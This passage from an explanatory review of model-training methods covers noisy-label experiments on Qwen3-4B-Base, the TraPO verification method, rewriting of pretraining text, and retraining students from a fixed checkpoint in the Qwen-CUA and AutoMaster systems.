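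They tested it by corrupting the answers to 800 problems. These are the average scores of Qwen3-4B-Base on six mathematics tests, starting from 24.8 before training:

| Wrong labels | Original labels kept | Labels replaced during training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 |

The wrong labels in these runs were strings that the student would almost never write, so they wasted problems but did not reward any mistake. Replacing them made those problems useful again. A wrong label that the student sometimes produces is more dangerous, because training reinforces it. With such labels, the method still raised scores by an average of 3.9 points across a range of error rates.

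The inequality for ILR helps explain why the gain was so small at 10 per cent, where there were few wrong labels to correct and many correct ones to spoil. Yang and colleagues' formula for the remaining errors includes only the wrong labels that the method corrects and omits the correct labels that a wrong majority may overwrite. Known answers for some problems would provide a check. *DE-Venus* (2026) describes TraPO, a method that compares how the student's majority answers develop on unlabelled problems and on a small set with verified answers. It trains only on the unlabelled problems whose answers develop similarly to those in the verified set.

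Pretraining can also involve choosing between old and new text. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), an already trained model rewrites passages of the pretraining text and judges possible continuations while a new model trains. These can include the original text, the rewrite and the new model's own attempts.

Two systems from the second half of 2026 follow ILR in retraining from the same starting point. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes one of them, a model that operates a computer. Between rounds, updated teachers write new demonstrations for tasks the student still fails, and people add more. Each round then trains a fresh model, so that improvements pass on through the data and not through weights that may have drifted. The paper warns against reading its progress from round to round as a controlled result, because the teachers, data and tasks all changed together.

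*AutoMaster* (2026) assigns revision to an AI agent. The agent writes instructions (called skills) for the teacher, selects from the teacher's demonstrations, and tests the student trained on the selection. If a weakness recurs, the agent can check whether the teacher ever demonstrated the missing behaviour and whether those demonstrations reached the training set. Every student starts from the same checkpoint, so a difference between two students must come from the demonstrations or from chance variation in training.
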